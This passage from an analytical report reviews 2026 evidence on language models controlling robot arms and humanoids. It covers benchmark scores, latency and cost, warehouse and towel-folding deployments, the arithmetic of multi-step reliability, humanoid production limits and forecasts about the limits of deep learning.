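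A program that Astra wrote in advance succeeded in 60% of the easier scenes and 30% of the harder ones. When Astra instead looked at the images and commanded the gripper itself, it succeeded in 90% of the harder scenes. Choosing from predefined motions based on text descriptions worked in only 25% of the easier scenes. The program identified objects well but failed almost every time on odd shapes such as clamps, because Astra had to anticipate every case before the robot moved. Toropov's company, Toloka, sells datasets, so a result that required no new demonstrations doesn't obviously promote its business.

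Skill libraries do better when the hard part is deciding what to do. HomeBody, a system from Caltech and Stanford, lets Astra call prepared skills on a Unitree G1 humanoid and gives the model a lasting memory of where things are. According to 智东西's *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统，让GPT-6 Astra帮人干活了* (2026), the robot threw away a milk carton and fetched medicine from a drawer it could not see at the start, without training for that room. The videos are heavily sped up, and the robot did not rummage through things, which people often do when they tidy.

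### Results before September

In a study published in July, Berman and colleagues had several language models move a simulated arm through kitchen tasks adapted from LIBERO, such as putting a plate on the stove. After each movement, the model received camera images and gripper force readings, then wrote out the hand's next movement. The simulator paused while the model generated its response. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of the tasks, and several others completed none.

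Newer models reached and grasped objects more often than older ones, but this progress was mostly not reflected in the success rate. The most useful aid was a cursor, a red cross that the model could move across the gripper camera's image to query which object was there and how far away it was. On ten tasks, the cursor raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. Depth maps of the whole scene made almost no difference. This resembles Cui and colleagues' result, in which a single 3D contact point accounted for much of the success in picking things up.

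Success rates were much higher when the language models supervised a trained policy, the vision-language-action model MolmoAct, though mainly because of the policy itself. On the standard tasks, MolmoAct did better alone than with any language model supervising it, because the supervisors kept overriding good movements. Mythos Preview overrode MolmoAct too often, so some older models did better as supervisors. But on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do, Mythos Preview was the only supervisor to solve a significant portion. A supervisor is therefore useful on tasks the policy cannot do, provided it can identify them.

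Anthropic sells the Claude models, and the study openly reports their failures. In one real-world trial, a model steering a four-legged robot detected a small rubbish bin, misclassified it as out of the way, and steered the robot into it.

### GPT-6 Astra on real arms and in simulation

RoboCurve ran one of the first tests to count Astra's successes on real hardware, connecting the model to two YAM arms. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes the set-up. At each step, Astra received the state of the arms and images from one overhead camera and two wrist cameras, then gave target positions for both grippers. It put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts. Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's competing model, did so in 8 of 20.

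RoboCurve then asked Astra to fit a round puzzle piece into its recess, and Astra succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts. In many of the failures, it found the piece, grasped its knob and carried it to the recess but could not get it in. Xu and colleagues' robot had the same trouble with screws until it practised. With only 20 attempts per task, Astra's success rates are uncertain (roughly 75–100% for the block and 1–32% for the puzzle piece), but the gap between them is too large to be due to chance.

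Simulation allows many more attempts. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) used 42 tasks from RoboDojo, a benchmark for general-purpose manipulation policies. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) used RoboMME, whose tasks require the robot to count, keep track of objects or repeat what it has been shown. 宋 (2026) reports in *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* that Nvidia used RoboLab-120, another simulated benchmark, in an October study.

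| Benchmark | Tested by | GPT-6 Astra's success (%) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMME | *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* | 92.1 | 60.8% for the best trained policy on the leaderboard |
| RoboLab-120 | Nvidia | 74.8 | 51.0% for the best specialised policy |
| RoboDojo | *An Unexpected Robot Policy* | 22.5 | Ranked above 40 public policies |

The RoboDojo test is the most informative because the researchers also ran GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, with the same interface, and it performed substantially worse. A better interface therefore can't explain the improvement. DeepSeek-Flash also did much worse than Astra with that interface, so language models in general don't have this ability.

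The other comparisons are between whole systems. RoboMME notes that the systems differ in training and in how they execute movements. The best trained policy reaches 75.5% with nine times as much training data, according to its developers, which narrows the gap to Astra from 31 points to 17.

Astra's score also depends on the harness. According to 宋, Nvidia's 74.8% came from running Astra inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Astra scored 66.3% when it generated actions directly. Since the set-up alone can shift the score by 8.5 points, a lead of five or ten points over a specialised policy would mean little. Astra's lead on RoboLab-120 is larger than that with either set-up, but Radar Digital's *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers* (2026) rightly notes that Nvidia's result doesn't demonstrate superiority on physical robots. Nvidia sells chips for both language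 models and robots, so it benefits whichever approach succeeds.

The choice of benchmark matters even more, since Astra's success rate ranges from 92.1% on RoboMME to 22.5% on RoboDojo. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) likewise warns that studies of particular benchmarks show only part of what Astra can do. According to 徐 (2026) in *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天*, Jim Fan, Nvidia's head of robotics research, posted shortly after Astra's release that it had taken his laboratory's robot framework to about 99% on every benchmark overnight. Nvidia's own study a month later reported 74.8%, so he must have been referring to easier benchmarks or a different set-up.

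RoboDojo also reports a test of Astra on a real robot that had to be stopped because Astra's actions were unsafe. Astra had large weaknesses in precise and two-handed tasks. Showing it one demonstration recorded with a different arrangement of objects lowered its success rate. In some episodes, though, it corrected its estimate of where something was after seeing a movement go wrong.

### GPT-6.2 Astra, knots and dishes

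OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The best evidence of how it performs on real hardware comes from Ember-0, a benchmark run by the robot infrastructure company XDOF. A two-armed robot attempts 16 tasks, 30 times each. The tasks include moving a crisp without crushing it, tilting a tray so that a ball rolls into a bowl, and pulling a towel to bring a distant soft toy within reach. Six identical stations working in parallel can complete all 480 runs in a day. People label the intermediate steps, failed grasps and collisions.

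量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that average success rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. With 480 runs per model, luck would rarely move such an average by more than four or five points. The largest gain was in picking up bread with tongs, where success rose from 10% to 90%, but that task accounts for only five of the 21.6 points gained overall.

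GPT-6.2 Astra also tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done on Ember-0 before. XDOF had recorded 143 valid attempts at the T-shirt without a success. Both tasks involve soft objects, and the robot had no touch sensors. These first successes don't show that the model can do either task reliably, but the knot is evidence against the view that such tasks can't be done until touch sensing improves.

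Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, had tried language models on physical arms in October. In November it moved to a simulated Unitree G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model works as a coding agent on ten household and light industrial tasks:

1. The model gets five practice episodes of a task, each in a different scene.
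2. It keeps only the files it wrote, such as notes and code.
3. It then faces ten new scenes, starting afresh each time from a copy of those files.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol, another OpenAI model, in 41. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 40 episodes of four tasks: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor, and walking to a goal, which every model could do. It succeeded in 21 of the 60 episodes of the other six tasks.

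The failures were in ordinary housework. Across all the models, the robot got a dish into the dishwasher rack in 5 of 90 episodes, and no episode ended with any laundry in the washing machine. Plates were probably hard because they need a secure grasp and have to stay in the hand while the robot moves. Softness doesn't explain the trouble with plates, since a plate is as rigid as a piano key.

### The Robot Intelligence Index and the RoboDojo board

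Different teams test different policies on different benchmarks, so comparing them all takes some statistics. Playground, which offers to evaluate developers' models, combines public results into a Robot Intelligence Index. It works like chess ratings. If policy A has a rating *R*<sub>A</sub> and policy B has *R*<sub>B</sub>, the odds that A outscores B on the same benchmark are

10<sup>(*R*<sub>A</sub> − *R*<sub>B</sub>)/400</sup> to 1.

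Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) rates GPT-6.2 Astra at 2051 and π<sub>0</sub>, the best policy in the index in October 2024, at about 1250. That gap of roughly 800 points means odds of about 100 to 1 in Astra's favor. Claude Fable 5.2 is second, so two language models rank above every dedicated robot policy. Over the two years to November 2026, the leader's odds against π<sub>0</sub> doubled about every five months, and since September they have doubled about every five weeks.

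These odds measure how often one policy beats another, but not by how much. A policy that scored 12% on every benchmark would always beat one that scored 10%, so its odds would be very high even though it failed nearly nine times in ten. Another Playground figure is closer to what a robot user would want to know. It is the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time, on five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the next three months.

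Language models have also improved at precision tasks. Playground found no measurable progress on them in the year to August 2026, but a 21-fold rise in the leader's odds since then. This fits XDOF's result with the tongs, and it makes RoboCurve's September figure of 2 in 20 a poor guide to what the newest models can do. However, the top language model still fully finishes only about one in ten of the hardest tasks in RoboDojo's tests on real robots.

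Language models don't lead every robot test. 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026) reported on 1 December that Manifold AI's dedicated model, WorldScape Policy 2.5-Preview, had taken first place on RoboDojo's simulation board with an average success rate of 36.05%. It is a world-action model that works by removing noise, and it uses no language-model agent. It can pick up a new task from one human demonstration without further training. The company says it succeeded on 66% of unfamiliar tasks, compared with 28% for a vision-language-action model.

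GPT-6 Astra briefly led RoboDojo in September with a success rate of about 22%. So diffusion-like policies are still competitive, at least in simulation, and the lead can change within weeks. But the best score on the leaderboard is 36%, so every policy on it fails most of the time.

### Delay and price

A language model is slow because it processes a long record of images and text, and often reasons at length, before each movement. On Ember-0, the average wait for a prediction fell from 15 seconds with GPT-6 Astra to 10.1 seconds with GPT-6.2 Astra. π<sub>0.6</sub> can replan every 0.4 seconds. A fast version of Manifold AI's policy produces a chunk of actions in under 40 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card.

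An arm bolted to a table can wait for a language model's next decision as long as nothing else in the scene moves, but a legged robot would fall over. Berman and colleagues estimated that balancing a legged robot in real time would take about 83 decisions a second, while language models at the time produced one every few seconds, even without reasoning. When the robot maker Galbot let Astra control a simulated walking robot, it paused the simulation during each call to the model. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), Galbot's report on these tests, gives 250 calls of almost 40 seconds each for a 30-second run, or about two and three-quarter hours of waiting.

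Galbot counted 1.132 billion tokens over 50 attempts at RoboDojo tasks under Astra's direct control, or about 23 million per attempt. Sharing the work with π<sub>0.5</sub> cut this to about 12 million. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At the input price, one direct attempt would cost about $226. The actual cost was presumably lower, because the model processes much of the same material again at every step and OpenAI charges a separate rate for stored text.

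Other tests were cheaper. Toropov paid about $5 per episode for putting objects in containers. For the hardest real-robot tasks in RoboDojo, Playground puts each completed task at about $115 and 30 minutes, including failed attempts. If one attempt in ten works, a single attempt takes about three minutes and costs about $11.50, so the cost per completed task would fall tenfold if the model always succeeded, even at the same token price. Engineering also helps. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) reports Astra agents with 14% higher success and 65% fewer tokens.

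In 第一财经's *Astra上线近90天后，机器人“大脑”企业心态变了* (2026), robot companies that have tried Astra broadly agree that it is good at understanding and long-range planning, but that it is slow, uses many tokens and still cannot do delicate work. Many of these companies sell robot models of their own, so they have an incentive to emphasise its limits. Several are nevertheless building harnesses in which Astra plans and a faster policy moves the arm. Galbot's tests give some support to this division of labour. When π<sub>0.5</sub> carried out the movements and Astra corrected its targets, the pair succeeded in 48% of attempts on a subset of RoboDojo tasks.

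Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra is far too large to run on board a robot, so a robot using it would probably still need a small local model in case the internet connection failed.

### Did OpenAI train Astra on robot data?

Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI trained Astra on robot recordings. If Astra learned to control arms from text, images and computer use alone, general training can replace much of the robot data. If its training also included thousands of hours of robot recordings, its scores would be evidence that robot data works.

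机器之心 and 徐 both say Astra was not built or specially trained for robots, but neither cites OpenAI for this. The launch announcement covers computer use, coding, science and security, and its benchmark tables contain no robot tests. That suggests robots weren't a priority, but it doesn't rule out robot training data, because companies rarely list what they train on.

OpenAI certainly had robot data. 凤凰网科技's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026) describes a San Francisco laboratory, started in February 2025, where about 100 people were collecting it in three shifts by January 2026. It is unknown whether any of this data was used for Astra.

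Playground believes, on indirect evidence, that the laboratories are now fine-tuning their models for robots. A coding agent controls a robot by writing code, so its rating on robots should follow its skill at coding, and across 21 language models it mostly does (the rank correlation is 0.81). But GPT-6.2 Astra's rating is 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, and Claude Fable 5.2's is 190 points higher. By the rating formula, those gaps multiply the odds of winning by about nine and three, respectively. A measure of general intelligence doesn't explain the gaps either, though Playground concedes that public results can't establish their cause.

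This is decent evidence that something besides coding skill improved between September and November. It is much less informative about the original GPT-6 Astra, which came out before October and so is one of the earlier models that Playground used to fit the trend. It is quite possible that robot data contributed little to the first Astra and a lot to its successor.

There is also an innocent explanation for the first jump. Practice at placing parts in a design program might well teach a model to name positions in space, though nobody has tested this directly. Williams notes that OpenAI's launch videos showed Astra building 3D models of a house and a car transmission, which made people wonder whether it could control robots. On BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, Astra scored 95.9% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 83.3%.

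### Consequences for the forecast

The largest gains of autumn 2026 came from general-purpose language models, not from the three methods in the forecast. As far as is publicly known, their developers did not build in rotation symmetry, and the models write a gripper's target as numbers, without a denoising step. This is some evidence against the claim that robots handled objects badly mainly because their networks had the wrong design.

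These tests support the case for 3D understanding more than the cases for geometric deep learning or diffusion models. Gan Ruyi (甘如饴), head of algorithms at the Chinese robot company 自变量, told 第一财经 that Astra had shown how a general model's understanding of 3D can improve manipulation. If he is right, robots do need 3D understanding, but a model can acquire it in general training, without a point cloud or a special encoder. Berman and colleagues found that whole-scene depth maps barely helped, which fits this view, though they tested older models.

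The results are encouraging for the compute claim but inconclusive. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.5 on RoboDojo with the same interface. But OpenAI also changed other things. For instance, Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training. Greater general ability also doesn't always carry over to robots. Between two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Argon and Carbon, the average coding percentile rose from 64 to 84, while the robot rating rose by only 70 points. GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating was 317 points higher than GPT-6 Astra's, with a much smaller improvement in coding.

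Reasoning is another possible explanation, though the evidence is mixed. Berman and colleagues found in July that extra reasoning made little difference to most Claude models. The exception was Mythos Preview, which scored 54 out of 100 at steering a simulated four-legged robot on the highest reasoning setting and 40 on a low one. To separate the effects of scale, robot data and reasoning, a laboratory would have to train the same model with and without robot recordings, at more than one level of compute, and test each version with short and long reasoning. No laboratory has published such an experiment, so people who think compute is the bottleneck and people who think data is can both cite Astra as evidence.

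The objection to the forecast also needs revising. Branch (a), that the gains from deep learning are flattening, is hard to reconcile with a success rate that doubled in two months on the same 16 real tasks. In branch (b), the argument that touch is a precondition is weaker than it was, but the argument about reliability has hardly changed. An owner would have to watch a robot do the dishes whether it succeeded at 20% or 41% of attempts, so the improvement brings it no closer to being trusted with them.

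OpenAI has acted on the optimistic reading. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company confirmed in November that it had disbanded its separate robotics team and moved the researchers to other groups. OpenAI had earlier favoured models that represent how the physical world works, such as video generators, but results like Astra's led it to reconsider. The decision shows what OpenAI's managers believe, and they have seen results that outsiders haven't. But they also had other reasons to simplify the company, since 宋 reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter and preparations for a possible stock-market listing.

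Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, notes that companies with robots on factory floors gather physical data specific to each site, which general datasets cannot reproduce (cited in O’Shei, 2026, *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*). A general model can't easily get such data from the internet.

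## Robots at work: reliability, speed and transfer to new settings

Robots in factories, warehouses and laundries make enough attempts to show how often they fail over months of use, which a laboratory test of 20 attempts cannot do. Rivière and Denain graded 14 tasks in their February 2026 survey for Epoch AI, 11 of which involve handling objects. For each task, they judged the best robot of any shape on reliability, speed, cost and transfer to new settings. They excluded robots that repeat scripted motions or that a person steers.

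| Grade | What it requires | Manipulation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have done only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown single skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Most of the required skills work fairly reliably in controlled settings | Sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
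| Pilot deployment | Robots do the task for real, in a limited area or role | None |
| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially and have proven their economic value | Picking and placing varied items |

All three navigation tasks were at the pilot or production stage.

The grades depend on how broadly Rivière and Denain defined each task. Connecting cables got a low grade because they defined it as work inside a cramped computer case. Yet the battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug flexible cables into battery packs, and claims 99% reliability at human speed. A robot can therefore do a narrow version of a task in a factory years before any robot can do the general version.

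### Warehouses

Rivière and Denain give two examples of picking and placing in production. Amazon's Vulcan is a fixed arm that stows goods in fabric shelves and picks them out. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads boxes from trailers and containers. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems are over 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%.

Amazon's engineers have published lower figures. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) analysed 100,000 attempts by a robot that does the same stowing job as Vulcan. The robot succeeded in 85.9% of them. In another 9.3%, it could not insert the item but kept hold of it, so the system could try again later. The other 4.8% were defects, mostly items that fell on the floor. The robot damaged something in 0.24% of attempts.

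The roboticists may have meant something else by reliability, such as the share of items a robot handles without human help, and Amazon's robot may have improved since early 2025. Still, interviews are weaker evidence than 100,000 attempts checked by human observers.

Stowing was also much harder when the robot had to push things around. It succeeded 90.7% of the time when the shelf already had enough room, but only 66.7% of the time when it first had to sweep other items aside. The share of defects rose from 3.6% to 9.7%.

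Much of the robot's success comes from its hardware and surroundings. Its gripper has a conveyor belt on each side to feed items onto the shelf, and a thin metal plank to push other items out of the way. A separate machine pulls back the elastic bands that hold items in. A person checks every item before it enters the system and removes unsuitable ones, such as liquids. Neural networks estimate the free space, but engineers designed the movements. The robot was already working commercially without a learned model to choose which item to put where. Adding one let it stow about 7% more items per hour.

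Even a 99% success rate may not be enough. *Robotics Levels of Autonomy* (Knuhtsen, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes companies that reached it between 2015 and 2022 and often still could not show that their robots paid for themselves. About 40% of failed picks required a person to stop the line, and recovery took about six minutes on average. At 600 picks an hour, a 1% failure rate would therefore stop the line for about 14 minutes per hour of picking, while a 0.01% rate would stop it for about nine seconds.

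Stretch has an easier job, since cardboard boxes are rigid and fairly uniform. Boston Dynamics (2026) advertises a rate of 600 to 800 boxes an hour for up to two shifts, and the robot can pick up boxes that fall. *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026) adds that the fleet now unloads about 800,000 a week. At 700 boxes an hour, 14 robots could do that in two eight-hour shifts, five days a week. The company names 11 customers across North America and Europe, so it probably has many more than 14, and they must spend much of their time idle or working below the advertised rate. The total shows that customers keep using Stretch, but not how often a person has to help.

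### From towels to furniture

The best evidence of sustained work with soft objects comes from Dyna Robotics, a Californian start-up. Rivière and Denain report that its robots folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and that 99% passed the quality check. In a separate 24-hour run, a robot folded more than 850 napkins without human help and succeeded 99.4% of the time. Failures cost less in this job than they would on a warehouse line, because someone can refold a badly folded towel.

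Dyna has since found more customers. *Napkin-Folding Robot Startup Dyna Robotics Eyes $3 Billion Valuation* (Faisal, 2026) reports that its robots began rolling out at the restaurant chain Din Tai Fung in August and also fold towels for the hotel chain Best Western. Dyna Robotics (2026) reports that its newer model, DYNA-2, learned from over a million hours of video recorded from people's own viewpoint. That is about 50 times as much as Zheng and colleagues used in their scaling experiment. But towels and napkins are uniform, so success with them is weak evidence that a robot can fold a family's laundry. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, and 75% on harder items such as jeans.

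Its robots did worse on the Robot Olympics, a set of challenges that includes unlocking a door with a key. They averaged about 52%, usually with less than nine hours of training data per task. These figures come from the company's own tests, so they measure what a robot can do with some preparation rather than how it performs at work.

The closest demonstration to furniture assembly in February was a robot at Berkeley that held shelf planks in position. A person drove all the screws, and one plank had special handles for the robot to grip. In cooking, robots had grilled meat and made a peanut butter sandwich, but no general-purpose robot had made pasta or a salad. In the grilling demonstrations, people had already peeled and cut the ingredients.

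Some of the missing skills have since appeared. ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026) reports Dyna's claim that its new robot can chop vegetables, load washers and stock shelves, and people have used GPT-6 Astra to slice cucumbers. These skills still fall short of Rivière and Denain's standard, which requires a robot to prepare complete meals and learn a new recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations.

There is now better evidence on tidying. In February, Figure showed a robot tidying a sofa area, but gave no sign that it could do the same elsewhere. Its September tests in unfamiliar homes show that such transfer is possible but unreliable, with 56% of whole tasks finished.

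### Twenty steps in a row

A robot that succeeds at each step 95% of the time finishes about 60% of ten-step jobs, but only 36% (0.95<sup>20</sup>) of 20-step jobs, such as clearing a table and loading the dishwasher. To finish 90% of those, it needs to succeed at each step about 99.5% of the time, or fail about a tenth as often.

This calculation assumes that one failure ruins the job, which is too pessimistic for a robot that notices its failures and tries again. Let *p* be the chance that one try succeeds, and *r* the share of failures that the robot both notices and can undo. The chance *s* that it eventually completes the step is

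*s* = *p* + *r*(1 − *p*)*s*, so *s* = *p*/(1 − *r*(1 − *p*)).

With *p* at 95%, the results are as follows.

| Failures the robot notices and can undo | Success per step | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% |
| Half | 97.4% | 59% |
| Nine in ten | 99.5% | 90% |

So a robot that recovers from nine failures in ten can do the whole job 90% of the time without getting better at the individual movements. This is a strong argument against multiplying together each movement's success rate and concluding that long household tasks are decades away.

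But the reply depends on *r*, which may be low. Amazon's stowing robot kept hold of the item in about two-thirds of its failures. If every retry had the same odds as the first attempt, unlimited retries would raise its success rate from 85.9% to 94.7%, and the remaining 5.3% of items would end in a defect. A chain of 20 such steps would succeed 33% of the time with retries and 5% without.

A retry may also be less likely to succeed than the first attempt. A glass that is too slippery for the gripper will probably still be too slippery a minute later. The robot can also misjudge whether it has succeeded, as when Cui and colleagues' system mistook a partly open cabinet door for an open one. Some tasks don't allow a second try. Rivière and Denain point out that timing makes many cooking errors, such as burning an onion, impossible to recover from. A small mistake can also make the next one more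 likely, which is the subject of the compounding-error theorems.

### Why transfer matters more than speed

Robots in Rivière and Denain's survey are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but they can make up for some of this by working longer hours. In March 2025, Amazon's robots stowed 224 items an hour, while people on the same floor stowed 243. At that rate, a robot working for 20 hours would stow about 4,500 items, more than twice what a person stows in eight hours.

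A robot that works at a fifth of a person's speed does four hours' worth of human work in a 20-hour day, so a warehouse might need two of them to replace one worker. In a home, the same robot can do what would take a person about an hour and a half while its owner is out for eight hours, and that may be all the housework there is. Slowness becomes a problem when something else sets the pace, such as a conveyor belt or a hot pan.

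Speed cannot make up for a robot's inability to handle new settings. A factory can keep its lighting, shelves and parts the same for years, and its engineers can retrain the robot when something changes. At home, people buy new pans, move the furniture and leave the dishwasher half full. Rivière and Denain found no tests of how kitchen robots cope with variations such as dried food on a plate. If the owner has to record new demonstrations after every change, the robot may take more time than it saves.

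Warehouse robots also have to handle unfamiliar items, since a single Amazon warehouse can hold more than a million different ones and new ones keep arriving. But the shelves and the robot's position are fixed, and the system can send anything difficult to a person. A household robot has to handle unfamiliar objects, rooms and requests at the same time, often with nobody there to take over.

Developers are now aiming for this wider kind of transfer. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) claims that the company's model can control two-armed robots it wasn't trained on, on new tasks in new places, for as little as $3 an hour. If independent use confirms this, developers would need to collect much less data on each robot. But a robot that can attempt a task in a new kitchen may still succeed less than 90% of the time.

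### How far to trust evidence from the field

Field evidence is most useful for measuring rare failures. A robot that succeeds in all 20 trials could still have a true failure rate as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it fails less than once in a thousand attempts takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Amazon's 100,000 attempts included 244 cases of damage, enough to identify the main causes, whereas 20 laboratory trials would probably have included none.

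But evidence from the field lags behind the laboratory, because a company has to test a robot, connect it to its other systems and run it for months before the record means much. GPT-6.2 Astra is only weeks old, so no business can yet have a long record with it. Rivière and Denain also note that the tasks robots already do commercially are simpler ones for which purpose-built systems work well. The record of those systems is therefore weak evidence of what newer learning methods can do. This may be changing, since HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* includes a 5 December report that Amazon is running a 62-billion-parameter model, about 17 times the size of π<sub>0.5</sub>, on 500 robots.

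Companies also choose what to publish, and they publicize new robots more than they publicize retiring them. In October 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, an Amazon system of several coordinated robot arms. Four months later, Amazon added a note to the page saying it no longer used Blue Jay in its operations but would keep using the underlying technology.

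Orders for humanoids should be read with similar caution. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) describes a four-year plan that depends on successful trials. Agility Robotics, which makes warehouse humanoids and joined the Nasdaq in November, has nine committed facilities and an order for 1,000 robots from a related party. Yet Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) found only one customer-confirmed deployment, and revenue of $174,362 for the first half of 2026.

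Even robots that have been delivered may not be handling objects. Nexithon Technologies cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that about 20,000 humanoids were installed in 2025 but only a few thousand were working. Most of the others were for entertainment. HumanoidMegaHub, citing Counterpoint Research, puts shipments in the first nine months of 2026 above 38,000 and attributes most of the recent growth to theme parks, shops and public venues.

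Videos are the least reliable evidence. Companies cut out failures, speed up the footage by as much as ten times and sometimes leave it unclear whether a person is controlling the robot. Rivière and Denain concluded that a clip of 1X's Neo robot watering plants was probably not autonomous. Figure's uncut hour of package sorting is much better evidence, because viewers can count the errors and time the work. The robot was over 95% accurate and about four times slower than an average worker. Long deployments can also involve hidden human help. Loki Robotics reported six months of eight-hour cleaning shifts, but said that many unusual situations had required remote control.

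### Hands, touch, batteries and price

Better networks cannot remove every obstacle. Blake (2026) writes in *Four Key Roadblocks for Humanoid Robot Deployment in 2026* that humanoid hands still regularly fail when they have to adjust to an object's properties in real time. Fortune (2025) quotes Cosima du Pasquier, the founder of a touch-sensing start-up, as saying that humanoids have "a very, very big hill to climb". She has a commercial interest in that view, but the roboticist Rodney Brooks also argues that dexterity depends on touch.

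Amazon's robot senses forces at high speed but still had trouble telling whether it had inserted thin or soft items properly. One soft toy caught on the edge of the shelf, bent and slid to the floor, and the robot didn't detect it. Hudson and colleagues attribute such failures to signals that are hard to interpret. Finer touch sensors might help, but so might a network that made better use of the existing signals, so it is unclear how much of the problem is due to hardware.

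Battery life is a more clearly physical limit. Blake puts it at two to four hours per charge for humanoids, so they would need one to five recharges or battery changes during an industrial shift of 8 to 12 hours. But this limits humanoids more than manipulation in general. An arm bolted to a bench can run on mains power, and Rivière and Denain found that wheeled robots last 10 to 20 hours.

Rivière and Denain list Figure's humanoid at $130,000, 1X's Neo at $20,000 and Unitree's G1 at $13,500, while Dream Labs notes that a pair of arms can cost as little as $2,000. If a professional cleaner charges $175 a visit, a $20,000 robot that replaced a weekly visit would pay for itself in a little over two years. A $100,000 robot would take 11 years, probably longer than it would last.

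Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, puts the cost of today's humanoid robots at about $100,000 and suggests that each doubling of production might cut it by 20%, as happened with solar energy. At that rate, reaching $20,000 would take just over seven doublings, which would raise production about 150-fold, from Todd's starting point of 10,000 robots a year to about 1.5 million.

### How fast factories could build them

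Even if robots learned to do most manual work tomorrow, there would be very few of them. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They distrust the trend because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Counterpoint's figures suggest that growth has stayed fast. Shipments in 2026 will total about 54,000 if the fourth quarter only matches the third.

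A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China with unlimited funding, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. Denain and Rivière assume that a typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers. The world makes about three million of these a year, enough for only about 500,000 humanoids even if robot makers bought them all.

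If demand surges at the end of 2027 because robots have become widely useful, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. That would be enough to bring Todd's price down to $20,000, but it would still be few robots compared with the billions of people who do physical work. Simpler machines could fill part of the gap, since manufacturers already make about 570,000 robot arms a year.

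The ceiling also depends on how much dexterity depends on complex hands. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if the rest of the industry adopted similar hands, each robot could need three or more times as many reducers. Physical Intelligence has done precise tasks with simple two-fingered grippers, so better learning methods could ease the shortage by making complex hands unnecessary.

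## Expert forecasts and the case that deep learning is reaching its limits

Denain and Rivière base their production figures on a scenario in which robots become widely useful at the end of 2027. Many people think that is far too early, often citing the limits of deep learning. Some think deep learning has stalled in general. Others think language models lack a specific ability, such as planning, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks robots can't learn dexterity without data about touch. Some of these claims have held up much better than others in 2026.

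### Has deep learning stalled?

People have claimed for years that deep learning is reaching its limits. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in March 2022 that it was hitting a wall, eight months before ChatGPT came out. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks recalls predicting in 2018 that the popular press would be declaring the era of deep learning over by 2020. He also predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he now counts language models as that next big thing. But they are deep networks, so their success is better evidence that deep learning had further to go.

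A more careful version comes from Thane Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*. Writing in March 2025, he expected models to keep getting better at predicting text, but without becoming much more useful. In his view, a language model can solve the problems whose solutions are in its training data, plus close variations on them. Reinforcement learning adds to this only where answers are easy to check. He drew several predictions from this picture:

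- GPT-5 would be a smaller improvement than GPT-4.5 had been, and the pattern would continue through GPT-6.
- Longer reasoning would probably not solve mathematics.
- Language models would still be tools in the 2030s, and would not become highly productive autonomous engineers.

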